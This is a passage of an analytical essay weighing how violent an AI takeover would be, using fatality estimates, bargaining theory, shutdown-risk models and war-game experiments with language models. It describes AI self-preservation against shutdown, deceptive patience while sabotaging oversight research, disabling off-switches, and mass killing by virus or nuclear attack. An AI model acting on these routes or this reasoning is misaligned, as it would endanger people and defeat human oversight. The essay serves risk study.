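In the replies about that transitional period, one commenter thought deliberate killing was by far the most plausible route to extinction, because people might launch missiles, build a rival AI or sabotage equipment, and an AI with enough robots could remove all of these threats with an engineered virus. Greenblatt had pointed out that human coups tend to kill few people, but the commenter thought the comparison was weak because coup leaders usually need a population to rule and an AI wouldn't.

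Greenblatt answered that some coup leaders don't need many people either, for instance in countries that get their income from minerals, yet keeping the coup bloodless is often still the best strategy. He said that in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of an AI takeover, the AIs kill people only when doing so makes almost no difference to their prospects. Killing people earlier would have added risk and provoked a stronger response, while the AIs could gain power steadily by waiting. He also asked what an AI would gain by killing 90% of people rather than 30%.

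Another commenter worried that an AI could set off nuclear weapons by hacking into launch systems or faking messages from human commanders, and then rebuild from whatever robots and factories survived. If several AIs were competing, each would have a reason to act first. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity, with under a billion immediate deaths, and the commenter conceded that their information about nuclear winter was out of date.

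If these commenters persuade someone to double the takeover component to 50%, total expected deaths rise from about 51% to 67%. The dispute over slight care changes the total much more, but doubling the takeover component matters more for the question of violence.

### A distribution with two peaks

John Clark Levin, who thinks highly of Greenblatt's work, published a different estimate in 2026. He expects a superintelligent AI to kill either almost everyone or almost no one:

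- 29%: everyone dies, or a tiny fraction survives in zoo-like conditions.
- 8%: the AI kills between 1% and 99% of people.
- 63%: it kills less than 1%.

One of Levin's reasons is that killing around half of humanity would require an unusual combination of capabilities and intentions. He compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle produce forces that kill only some of the passengers. Weapons also tend to become more powerful than they need to be. Within a few decades of Hiroshima, humans could destroy a city centre tens of thousands of times over, and Levin sees no reason why a fast-improving AI would stop at the power to kill half of us. Electronics also tolerate a much wider range of climates than people do, so an AI that remade the planet for its own purposes would probably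 leave it unfit for any of us.

His other main reason is that societies protect their members well until the protection fails. In a pandemic, hospitals and drug factories hold deaths down, but once patients overwhelm the hospitals and the factories close, deaths can rise more than tenfold. An army can shield civilians from a genocidal enemy for years, but massacres may follow quickly when it loses. Levin likewise expects that people would either stop a hostile superintelligence early or see their defences collapse, leaving nothing to prevent extermination. He also thinks that people would fight back and that AIs may behave irrationally.

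The airliner comparison is weaker than it looks, because a war or virus can devastate some countries and spare others, whereas everyone on a plane crashes together. Participants in another discussion easily listed ways for about a billion people to die: nuclear war, a bioweapon that an AI uses to destabilise its rivals, the slaughter of a population it considers risky, or environmental damage from competing AIs. One of them guessed, with low confidence, that such events would typically kill around a billion. The Second World War killed a share of the world's population equal to about 300 million people today. The argument about collapsing defences is better than the airliner comparison, since it explains why deaths might not stop at a billion once hospitals, power and food supplies fail.

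If Levin is right that nearly every takeover would kill either everybody or nobody, the average share of people killed is almost the same as the share of takeovers that kill everybody. Greenblatt's estimate that the takeover itself would kill 25% of people on average would then mean that about a quarter of takeovers are violent. But he gives only a 5% chance of extinction from that cause, so he must expect many takeovers to kill some people but not everybody.

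Levin says that his figures imply about 89% expected fatalities if a takeover happens, far above Greenblatt's 50%. He doesn't show the sum, but one can reconstruct it. If the 8% of intermediate cases kill half of humanity on average, they add 4 points to the 29 from near-total death, making 33. Dividing by all the cases in which more than 1% of people die gives

(29 + 4) / (29 + 8) = 33/37 ≈ 89%

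The match suggests that Levin counted only those 37 of the 100 points as takeovers, though he doesn't define takeover in his estimate. If so, he has left out every bloodless takeover, and mass death follows from takeover by definition.

The 63% must include futures in which humans stay in charge, but it could also include many in which AIs take power without killing anyone. The table shows how Levin's figure changes if some of those futures count as takeovers. The numbers in the first column are invented.

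| Bloodless takeovers among the 63 points | All takeovers | Expected deaths given takeover | Share of takeovers with mass death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 89% | 100% |
| 10 | 47 | 70% | 79% |
| 29 | 66 | 50% | 56% |
| 63 | 100 | 33% | 37% |

With 29 percentage points of bloodless takeovers, Levin's expected deaths are the same as Greenblatt's. The apparent gap between 89% and 50% could therefore come entirely from what each counts as a takeover. In the last column, Levin's lowest category extends to 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, so an AI that killed 50 million while seizing power would be grouped with AIs that killed no one.

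## Why would two sides fight if a deal costs less?

How many people die while AIs are taking power depends first on whether the two sides fight at all. Political scientists have long asked why states fight, since war destroys things that both sides want. Writers on AI now borrow the version of this puzzle in Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Even a government that hopes to gain a lot from a war would do better to get the same result without the deaths and the expense, and so would its enemy. Explaining a war therefore means showing what kept the two sides from agreeing on that result beforehand. Theories that treat war as a failure to reach a deal both sides would prefer to fighting are known as the *bargaining model of war*.

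### The range of possible deals

Suppose an AI and humanity both want the same stock of land, energy and computing power, and call the total 1. If they fight, the winner takes everything, and the AI wins with probability p. Fighting itself causes losses of a to the AI and h to humans, both measured as shares of the total. On average, the AI gets p − a from a war, and humans get 1 − p − h.

A deal gives the AI a share x and leaves 1 − x to humans. The AI does better than by fighting if x is more than p − a. Humans do better if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − h, which is the same as x being less than p + h. So both sides prefer a deal to war whenever

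p − a < x < p + h

This range is a + h wide, so there is always room for a deal if war costs anything.

For example, if the AI has a 70% chance of winning (p = 0.7), with a = 0.1 and h = 0.2, the AI can expect 0.6 from fighting and humans can expect 0.1. The war destroys the remaining 0.3. Any deal that gives the AI between 0.6 and 0.9 leaves both sides better off than fighting.

Slantchev's lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), draw out two less obvious results. First, peace doesn't depend on who holds what at the start. Humans now hold nearly everything, and an AI with a 70% chance of winning would rather fight than accept that. But humans would rather give up 60% than fight, so the division changes and there is still no war. Second, a side certain to lose can keep something. If the AI is certain to win (p = 1), the lowest share it would accept is 90%, because conquering humans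 would cost it the equivalent of 10%. Humans might therefore keep up to 10%.

In this model, an AI can take over without bloodshed if humans give up most of the world's resources because it would otherwise seize them. The model is therefore useful mainly for judging whether a takeover would be violent, and much less for judging whether one would happen.

Fearon sets aside wars that leaders start irrationally, or because they enjoy the gains while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Among rational states that each act as a single agent, he thinks war has essentially two explanations. The two sides may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it, or one of them may be unable to promise credibly that it will keep to a deal. He also considers a third explanation, that some disputes are over things nobody can divide, such as which prince sits on the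 throne of Spain, but finds it less convincing because states can usually offer compensation or take turns. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that a range of deals exists in such disputes too.

### Do different values lead to war?

Matthew Barnett uses this theory to argue that AIs with strange goals would probably not fight us. He was commenting on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung that Chris Leong (2024) shared on the Effective Altruism Forum. Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, partly because doing so would serve many different misaligned goals.

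Barnett replied that economists often model people as caring nothing for strangers. They make the same assumption about firms and countries, he said, and their models rarely predict war as the normal state. In his view, powerful groups mostly leave weaker ones alone because war is expensive and risky, and moral restraint has little to do with it. The formula above partly supports him, because it allows for a deal even if the AI doesn't care about humans, as long as the AI would lose something by fighting them.

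Barnett also asked how people would expect genetically engineered humans, or human minds running on computers, to treat the rest of us once they were far more capable. In his experience, most people predict trade and compromise. When he asks why AIs would be different, they say that the engineered humans would share our values. Barnett thinks the losses from war are enough to explain the peace that they attribute to shared values. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he says he expects unaligned AIs to campaign for legal rights, get jobs and exchange their labour for property rather than go to war. Tomasik (2013) had argued earlier, in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, that agents with different values may each expect to gain more from compromising than from fighting for everything.

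Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, answered Barnett in the same discussion. He had looked into the research on war and found economists "still pretty confused" about it. The simplest model implies that rational agents settle, yet wars happen, and researchers don't agree on which more complicated model best explains them. Since many of the complications lead to war, he thought war might be the default "in some sense". He also thought that people's concern for each other must explain some of today's peace.

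Barnett was sceptical, because people presumably had empathy in 1500 too, when war was more common. He suggested other reasons for the decline in war, such as greater wealth, more long-distance trade and older populations, without much confidence in any of them. Wei Dai said he meant that there would have been even more wars without empathy, both then and now.

Both positions are consistent with the model, because values can change the cost of war. An attacker who cares about the people on the other side counts their deaths as a loss. If this adds 0.1 to the AI's cost in the example, the AI would accept 0.5 instead of 0.6, and the range of deals widens from 0.3 to 0.4. An AI that didn't care about humans would not have this extra reason to settle. So Barnett is right that different values don't rule out a deal, but they can make one harder to reach.

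### When the two sides disagree about who would win

The calculation so far assumes that both sides agree on p. Suppose instead that the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.7 and humans put the AI's chance at 0.3. The AI expects 0.6 from a war, so it demands at least 0.6. Humans put their own chance of winning at 0.7 and expect to lose 0.2 in the fighting. That leaves them 0.5, so they offer the AI at most 0.5, and no deal satisfies both sides.

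More generally, bargaining fails when the AI's estimate of its chances exceeds the humans' estimate by more than a + h, the total cost of the war. Here the estimates differ by 0.4 and the war costs 0.3. If they differed by only 0.2, some deal would still be better than war in the eyes of both sides.

Wei Dai gave a more lopsided example, in which the AI thinks it has a 99% chance of winning and humans think they have a 50% chance. Their estimates of the AI's chance of winning differ by 49 percentage points, so the two sides fight unless they expect the war to destroy about half of everything at stake. Barnett accepted that human irrationality could cause a war like this. He called it plausible, meaning a probability above 10%, but not the default outcome. He pointed out that humans are already irrational and most of them are not at war at any given time, so he didn't see why replacing one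 irrational party with a rational one would make things worse. Wei Dai replied that people can use past wars between humans to judge their chances, but have no such experience of fighting AIs.

An exchange between the two men partly inspired *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, a longer paper by the philosopher Simon Goldstein in the journal *AI and Society*. Goldstein argues that the standard causes of war would be unusually strong between humans and AIs that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as we are. By war he means any large-scale, sustained and violent conflict fought to achieve a goal. This could be a civil war or guerrilla campaign inside existing countries as well as a war between an AI state and human states.

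One reason is that it is hard to measure what AI systems can do. A developer can report the percentage of test questions that a system answers correctly, but nobody knows how to convert that into a chance of winning a war. Developers don't write a system's plans, and they have little insight into how it arrives at them. It may also behave differently in a new situation than it did in testing. The war might take place largely over computer networks, against an enemy that biological and chemical weapons may not harm.

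Goldstein considers the objection that if victory is equally hard for both sides to predict, they might still agree about the odds. In the example, if both sides thought they had an even chance of winning, they would both accept any deal from 0.4 to 0.7. He answers that AIs and humans may analyse the same evidence differently. He also expects many people to dismiss the idea that an AI could fight at all. Humans who were certain of winning would put p at zero and offer at most 0.2, the cost they would save by not fighting.

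He adds that both sides may bluff, which is closest to Fearon's own explanation. Ignorance alone shouldn't cause a war between rational governments, because they could tell each other what they know. But each can get better terms by exaggerating its strength, so neither can simply believe the other. Governments also hide strength. Many Russians looked down on Japan's army before the war of 1904–05, and a historian Fearon cites suggests Japanese secrecy may have contributed. An AI would face a similar choice. It could prove its power by shutting down an electricity grid, but that might kill people, and it would show humans which weakness to repair.

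Goldstein assumes that both parties act more or less rationally, yet some of his reasons depend on people making mistakes. Fearon mentions a result by the mathematician Robert Aumann that rational agents can't knowingly "agree to disagree" about the probability of an event. On this view, human overconfidence departs from the theory. Barnett accepts that overconfidence could cause a war, but more accurate information might then prevent it.

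### When one side is about to become stronger

Two sides with accurate information can still fight if the balance of power is about to change. Suppose everyone agrees that the AI has a 30% chance of winning now and will soon have a 90% chance. If humans fight now, they can expect 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. If they wait, the AI will demand at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, leaving humans at most 0.2, so they do better by attacking now.

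A lasting deal would be better for both sides than war. If the AI took 0.4 permanently, humans would get 0.6 instead of the 0.5 they expect from fighting, and the AI would get twice the 0.2 it expects from a war now. But once the AI has a 90% chance of winning, it can break the agreement and demand 0.8, and humans know this in advance. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal fails because one side can't credibly promise to keep it later.

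Wei Dai thought this was perhaps a likelier cause of war than disagreement about the odds. To accept a deal, humans would have to believe that the AIs wouldn't dispossess them once the AIs were stronger. Even if the AIs found a way to guarantee this, humans might be unable to tell whether the guarantee was a trick. He expected that humans who agreed to peace would probably soon lose what they had, either gradually or all at once.

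Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large shifts in power. AI systems improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more data and computing power. They sometimes gain a particular ability suddenly. And developers increasingly use AI to improve AI, which could accelerate progress. He compares the danger to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which aimed to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons.

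The rising side might be able to prevent a war by offering concessions while it is still weak, a possibility Fearon raises. In the example, the AI could leave everything to humans until the shift and take 0.8 afterwards. If the periods before and after the shift were equally valuable, humans would average (1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 they expect from fighting. If the period before the shift accounted for less than 37.5% of the total value, humans would average less than 0.5, and the concessions would not be enough to prevent war. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon in which rational agents may still be able to avoid war if power shifts continuously. He therefore considers sudden jumps in ability among the most dangerous developments.

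Some deals would also shift power between the two sides. Humans might want an off-switch, but an AI that accepted one would be weaker in every later negotiation. An AI might want the right to improve itself, but even a limited right would make it stronger. Goldstein compares this with the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the high ground gained a military advantage. The two sides can't simply compromise, because each concession changes what the other side can demand next.

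In this example, humans start the war while the AI has only a 30% chance of winning. To do that, they must see the shift in power coming and agree to act. An AI that expects to become stronger has a strong reason to look harmless in the meantime. Goldstein thinks the AI might also strike first because it expects an attack, but this would make sense only if striking first improved its odds or reduced its losses. Otherwise, its expected payoff from a war now is just 0.2 whoever starts it, so it loses nothing by waiting to see whether the attack comes.

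"Fighting now" needn't be violent either. While a system still runs only on its developer's computers, humans may be able to switch it off without hurting anyone. A war is more likely if they notice the danger once the AI can resist but before it is too strong to attack. If they notice after that, they may have to give in.

### How far would a war escalate?

Goldstein's third concern is that an AI and humans might be unable to keep a war within limits. This would affect the number of deaths more than the chance that a war starts. He uses a simple game in which each side chooses between limited and total war:

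| | Humans fight a limited war | Humans fight a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **AI fights a limited war** | 0.4 each | AI 0, humans 0.3 |
| **AI fights a total war** | AI 0.3, humans 0 | 0.1 each |

Both sides do best if both hold back. But a side that expects the other to wage total war should wage it too, because it then gets 0.1 instead of 0. If q is the probability that the other side holds back, then holding back is worth 0.4q on average, and total war is worth 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q). These are equal when q is 0.5, so holding back makes sense for a side only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same.

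The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies can reach this level of trust without talking if there is an obvious place to stop, which he called a *focal point*. People who win a prize only if they all write down the same positive number tend to write 1. In war, a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons can be a focal point. Schelling thought such limits work better when they apply to both sides, so that each can answer a violation in kind. For instance, a government may spare enemy cities so that the enemy spares its own.

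An AI might have no civilians or cities to protect. A ban on biological weapons would protect only humans, so humans would have little to offer the AI in return. Data centres are also often in or near cities, and humans might be unable to bomb them without killing many of their own people. Goldstein worries that a war without such limits could "move inescapably towards total war".

If he is right, the estimated average number of deaths in takeovers that involve fighting should be higher. That would raise Greenblatt's 25% for the takeover itself without making violence more frequent.

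However, AIs would still need chips, power stations and data centres, all of which humans can attack. Goldstein suggests a remedy that relies on this, based on the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal that enemies publish "price lists" for acts of war. Humans could announce in advance which computing cluster they would destroy if an AI destroyed a particular city. This might create a limit where none exists naturally, if the AI can't move its work elsewhere and the clusters aren't in the middle of other cities.

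### What would make a deal easier?

Goldstein proposes remedies for each cause of war. To reduce disagreement about the odds, he recommends war games, better tests of the abilities that matter in a military conflict, and more research into how AI systems reach their decisions. These measures would not solve the commitment problem, because humans who could measure an AI's progress accurately would see more clearly that its chance of winning was about to rise from 30% to 90%.

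He suggests addressing that problem by limiting how fast AI systems improve and preventing them from improving themselves. If a limit held the AI's later chance of winning to 55% in the example, the AI could demand at least 0.45, and humans could keep up to 0.55, slightly more than they would get by attacking. The limit would have to bind every developer that could build a dangerous system, including those in rival countries.

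Other proposals would give AIs a place in human institutions or a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. A border would give both sides a recognisable place to stop fighting. Citizenship in existing democracies, or a democratic AI state, might help because democracies almost never go to war with each other. But nobody knows whether this pattern among human societies would extend to AIs. Land and political rights would also make AIs more powerful, so humans who already feared a shift in power might see these concessions as dangerous.

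Goldstein would like AIs to analyse evidence as humans do, so that both sides arrive at similar odds. He also suggests building AIs that think very differently from one another, so that they find it harder to unite against us. These proposals are in tension, because AIs will become more alike as they all become more like humans.

Trade is the remedy closest to Barnett's argument. Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib proposed giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts in their 2024 paper, *AI Rights for Human Safety*. AIs with these rights could profit from trading with humans, and would lose that profit if they went to war.

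In the model, lost trade is a further cost of fighting. In the earlier case, the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.7 and humans put it at 0.3. If war would also end trade worth 0.05 to each side, the least the AI would accept and the most humans would offer would both be 0.55, just enough for a deal. A deal is harder to reach when the AI's chance of winning is set to rise from 30% to 90%. Trade would then have to be worth 0.15 to each side, and remain so after the AI became stronger. If the AI no longer needed anything humans sell, its contract rights would give it no reason to keep the peace with them.

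### From conditions to a probability

Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs of roughly human power. He accepts that bargaining models would be of little interest if AIs were vastly stronger, and compares that situation with people stepping on anthills. In the formula, this means p is close to 1 and a is close to 0. Some deals would still be possible, because humans would give up a lot to survive. But humans could get no more than a, the amount the AI would lose by fighting, and an AI that loses almost nothing by fighting has little reason to negotiate. Whether it would have any reason to kill people is a separate question. The theory is most useful if AIs stay at roughly human strength for a long time. If that stage lasts only a few months, there may be little time for either war or bargaining.

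The model also assumes only two sides. Goldstein argues that it applies equally to one powerful system, a swarm of identical copies or a government of different AIs, as long as they can act together. Barnett doubts that AIs would act together. He notes that people who control more than 99% of the world's wealth could in principle unite and conquer everyone else, but they don't coordinate to do it, and AIs might not either. He thinks a war involving AIs probably wouldn't have all the humans on one side and all the AIs on the other. If some AIs fought on the human side, or two countries used AIs against each other, there would be no single p for a human–AI war.

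Even with two clear sides, the chance of war depends on how large their disagreement about the odds is compared with the losses from fighting. The next table uses invented figures. "Disagreement" means how much higher the AI's estimate of its own chance of winning is than the humans' estimate of that same chance. Each column treats every value in its range as equally likely.

| Total cost of war (a + h) | Chance of war if disagreement is between 0 and 0.6 | Chance of war if disagreement is between 0 and 1 |
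|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 50% |

The estimated chance of war ranges from 17% to 90%, and none of these estimates accounts for shifts in power. Goldstein says only that the chance is significant, which is consistent with all of them.

Humans might win a war, so knowing the probability of war would not be enough to tell us how likely a takeover is to be violent. Suppose 40 of 100 conflicts lead to war and the other 60 end in deals that give AIs effectively all power. If AIs win 30% of the wars, 12 of the 72 takeovers are violent, or about 17%. If they win 90%, 36 of 96 are violent, or about 38%. Nobody has measured how often AIs would win, what a war would cost them, or how far the two sides would disagree about the odds. The bargaining model can therefore identify conditions that make war more likely, but it can't be used to calculate the probability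 that a takeover would be violent.

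## Does a stronger AI need less violence?

The bargaining model takes each side's chance of winning as given, but strength also affects how an AI would try to win. A weak AI might have to kill or threaten people to have any chance of taking power, while a much stronger one might manage it without hurting anyone. Time matters too, because an AI that expects its developer to switch it off next month can't wait for a safer opportunity.

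### Weak and hurried, or strong and patient

Denkenberger, who ran the December 2025 poll on AGI doom, thinks a takeover is less likely to be violent if the model has copied itself out of its developer's control, because it can then wait and improve itself. He contrasts this with a model that expects its developer to shut it down and replace it within about a year. That model has a reason to attempt a takeover even if it will probably fail, since it won't get another chance. Denkenberger expects such an attempt to need violence, though the model might only threaten violence to blackmail humanity.

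In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to cause more deaths because they would find it harder to make success very likely without killing people. If an AI has a 95% chance of taking over without killing anyone, killing people can add at most five percentage points, and it might provoke resistance or destroy things the AI needs. An AI with a 20% chance could gain up to 80 points, so it has more reason to accept those risks.

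Greenblatt has described takeovers of both kinds. AIs no smarter than people, but fast and well coordinated, might secretly build up their own robots and factories and then release biological weapons that kill most of humanity. They would be gambling that robots or a few human loyalists could keep their industry running. In another scenario, which he thinks may be the most plausible, the AIs seem to behave well while people hand them more computing power, more industry and eventually the armies. Meanwhile, they sabotage any research that might expose them. By the time they act openly, resistance might be pointless, and they might not need to kill anyone.

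An AI that could wait might still act early. Greenblatt's main reasons are that another AI might move first, that humans might get better at controlling AI, and that the AI might want things soon. Better monitoring makes a takeover less likely to succeed, but it also gives a misaligned AI a reason to act before its chances fall further. Greenblatt hopes to make AIs choose between acting early and losing their chance, because people might catch an early, aggressive attempt and use it as evidence of the danger. The attempt could also kill many people before it failed, so good safeguards might make takeovers rarer but the remaining attempts more violent.

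A hurried AI faces a deadline, whereas an impatient one cares much less about next year than about today. Greenblatt thinks most kinds of impatience make a takeover less likely, because the AI would put much less value on rewards that came only once the takeover was complete, and would be readier to accept a deal from humans in the meantime.

### Why a strong AI might still kill

A stronger AI has less need to kill people, but it can also kill them more easily and with less risk to itself. If an AI already has a 99.9% chance of success, killing people can raise that chance by at most a tenth of a percentage point. That may still be reason enough if killing them takes almost no effort and carries almost no risk. *But why would the AI kill us?* raises this worry with the question "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" What an AI this strong does therefore depends mostly on whether it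 has some reason to spare people, such as the slight care for them or the trade that Greenblatt relies on for his estimate.

Levin doubts that people would die passively while AI-run industry spread around them. For that to happen, the AI would have to disempower everyone almost instantly. It would also have to care about people just enough to choose a bloodless takeover that was probably worse for it, but too little to mind killing billions of them afterwards. Levin thinks people who saw that the oceans were going to boil would fight desperately. Either they would defeat the AI before it became too strong, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat.

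If Levin is right, many takeovers that begin without bloodshed would end in mass killing. But people can only resist if they know what is happening and have the means to fight. In Greenblatt's story of the patient AI, they have neither, since the AIs control the armies and much of the information. An AI that strong might also be able to disarm or confine people rather than kill them. Levin's argument is strongest for AIs that people could still hurt but probably not defeat.

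People might also unite more readily against an AI than they do in a civil war. One participant in a forum discussion argued that factions in a civil war want different things, whereas an AI takeover would be bad for nearly everyone. But they admitted that humanity's record of coordinating on global problems is far from perfect. A united humanity would make a takeover less likely to succeed but give a struggling AI more reason to use force.

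The argument about patience is weaker if there are several AIs, because an AI that could safely wait ten years alone may have to act this year to beat a competitor. Greenblatt's point that one of many rogue AIs might gain from mass killing also matters more as their number grows. If each of ten AIs independently had a 5% chance of gaining from mass killing, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of them would gain from it.

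AIs might also fight each other, and people could die as bystanders. A participant in the same forum discussion thought that even a small difference in goals could break up an alliance between two powerful AIs if both pursued their goals single-mindedly. The participant compared humans in such a war to animals in human wars. Some animals may benefit, but humans keep most of the power. But fierce early competition between AIs could help people by giving them time to react before one AI dominated the rest.

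Nuclear war might be the quickest way for an AI in a race to win, as the commenter who worried about hacked launch systems argued. The commenter thought clumsy robots that could build better ones would probably exist by then, but didn't know how well the robots would withstand the electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions. An AI with plenty of time would have little reason to risk its own chips and power stations this way, so this scenario mostly supports the view that hurried AIs are more dangerous.

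### A model of shutdown risk

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) works out when an AI gains by getting rid of human control. The AI receives a reward r at every time step while it is running. Each step of delay multiplies the value it places on a reward by γ, the *discount factor*, which is between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for a far-sighted AI. As long as humans are in control, they have a probability p at each step of shutting the AI down for good.

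If the AI complies for ever, its expected total reward is

r + γ(1 − p)r + γ²(1 − p)²r + … = r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

Alternatively, it can "confront" the humans immediately. It pays a one-off cost C and receives no reward in that step, but from then on nobody can shut it down. Its total is

−C + γr / (1 − γ)

The AI does better by confronting humans if the second total is larger. The table gives three of Saklakov's examples.

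| Discount factor γ | Shutdown risk per step p | Value of complying | Value of confronting | Confronting pays if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.25r | 99r − C | C is below 48.75r |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5.26r | 9r − C | C is below 3.74r |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.33r | r − C | Never |

In the first row, the AI would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to escape a 1% risk of shutdown per step, while in the last row it wouldn't confront humans even if it lost no reward by doing so.

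In this model, patience makes an AI more likely to turn on humans. The apparent conflict with Denkenberger comes from two meanings of patience, since Saklakov's patient AI values the distant future and Denkenberger's has time to prepare. Saklakov assumes that a confrontation always succeeds and always has the same cost, so preparing brings no benefit and an AI that is going to act should act at once. He acknowledges that the analysis would be more complex if waiting made the AI more capable.

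Both assumptions are easy to relax, and the results then support Denkenberger. Suppose first that a confrontation can fail, and that failure gets the AI shut down. With γ at 0.99 and a 1% shutdown risk per step, complying is worth 50.25r and success is worth 99r. Even if the attempt itself carries no penalty, the AI needs a chance of success above 51%. If the shutdown risk is 10% per step, complying is worth only 9.17r, and the AI should make the attempt if its chance of success is a little over 9%. An AI that expects to be shut down soon is therefore willing to make an attempt that will probably fail.

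Suppose that success is certain but the AI would lose less by waiting. An open fight today would reduce its payoff by 30r, while quietly disabling human controls after ten steps of preparation would reduce it by 5r. (Both figures are invented.) Fighting today is worth 99r − 30r = 69r. If the risk of shutdown is 1% per step, waiting is worth about 86r, so the AI waits. If the risk is 10%, waiting is worth about 36r, because the AI will probably be shut down before it is ready, so it fights today. Fighting today becomes the better choice once the risk exceeds about 3.3% per step.

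Even with these changes, the calculation is about control, not violence. Saklakov's "confrontation" can mean using force, evading oversight or disabling an off-switch. C measures the AI's losses rather than human deaths, so the AI might lose very little by releasing a virus that killed billions, while a bloodless takeover could take years of expensive preparation.

Saklakov also argues that if an AI would lose nothing by confronting humans, there can be no stable peace. Rational humans would see the danger and try to shut the AI down first, and the AI would expect this. The argument assumes that humans know the AI's incentives, which Saklakov thinks could be extremely hard to verify. It also leaves out the kind of deal Fearon's theory allows. If humans could credibly promise never to shut the AI down, p would be zero and complying would be worth 100r. Confronting would be worth at most 99r,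 so the AI would have no reason to confront them.

### Trading or stealing

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about far-sighted AIs. He imagines a superintelligent AI that wants to make paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc that humans own, which it can either buy or steal.

If humans can punish theft, and punishing it costs them less than putting up with it, the AI does better by buying. Thompson then takes this protection away and makes the humans' position worse in three steps:

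- The AI is too strong to punish, but there are other equally strong AIs, and humans can move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory. An AI that takes everything drives them away, so it may take only part of what they produce.
- One AI dominates and nobody can leave. But people who lose everything have no reason to go on producing, so the AI may tax them instead.
- The AI has only one chance to take anything. Humans respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal, and the AI may pay in advance for them to make more.

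The first two of these have the same condition for restraint. Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything now, T what it gets in each period by taking a moderate share, and s what it can get in each later period after taking everything once. With a discount factor δ, the AI holds back if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

For example, suppose S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2. The AI taxes instead of stealing if δ is at least 4/8, or 0.5. At a δ of 0.9, taxing is worth 60 in total and stealing is worth 28. At a δ of 0.3, taxing is worth about 8.6 and stealing about 10.9, so a short-sighted AI steals everything.

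Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI and humans who can neither punish it nor escape to a rival. He expects a superintelligence to be far-sighted, because software that can be backed up has no natural lifespan. He also warns against a proposal to make AIs safer by having them care only about the near future. Such AIs might be less inclined to seek power, but a powerful one that did take resources might do so more destructively.

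The weakest assumption is that the AI earns less once it has ruined the humans. This would be false if its robots could work the mines better than people do. If s were 7 instead of 2, the AI would get more in every period by taking everything than by taxing, so it would take everything however patient it was. Thompson replies that even an AI that was better than us at everything might leave simple work to people and save its computing power for harder problems. That makes sense only if people produce more for the AI than it could get from their land and energy without them. He also considers an AI that needs nothing humans have, which would have little reason to steal and which humans might pay to limit harms such as pollution. But an AI with no use for human workers could still want their land.

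Restraint in Thompson's model is also compatible with takeover, since an AI that taxes a population with no power to refuse has already taken control. Thompson compares this AI to a rational autocrat, or even to a slave-owner who keeps his slaves healthy because they produce more. The model doesn't cover how the AI gained that position or whether it would kill people it considered a threat.

Saklakov's and Thompson's results are compatible because one concerns whether an AI takes control and the other how it treats people afterwards. Far-sighted AIs might take over more often but kill people less often when they do. In an invented example, short-sighted AIs take over in 10 of 100 futures, 8 of them violently, and far-sighted AIs take over in 40, 10 of them violently. Far-sightedness then cuts the violent share of takeovers from 80% to 25% but raises the overall chance of a violent takeover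 from 8% to 10%.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how current AI systems behave under military pressure by having language models play or advise national leaders. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an early experiment in which models responded to one another over a simulated 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 options ranging from negotiation to starting a conflict. All the models were prone to sudden escalation, with no predictable pattern in its timing, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation.

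Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate version. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played the leader of a nuclear superpower, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. They then moved simultaneously, each announcing an intention and choosing an action, which could differ from the announcement. Actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The software occasionally replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and only that player knew it was an accident.

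Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning smaller ones for military targets, in 86% of its games. Gemini did so in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini deliberately chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated moves that were already extreme. Eight of the options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing.

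The most relevant result is that GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. In games without one, it was usually passive. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of those games, and its median peak escalation was 175, roughly the level of nuclear posturing, on a scale that ends at 1,000. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time, and the median peak was 900. In one game, Claude was close to total victory with one turn left and treated GPT-5.2's restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

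This looks like the behaviour Denkenberger expects from a hurried AI, but the evidence is limited. Only 12 games had deadlines, and each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario. Claude's escalation typically peaked at about 850 with or without a deadline, so time pressure doesn't affect all models alike.

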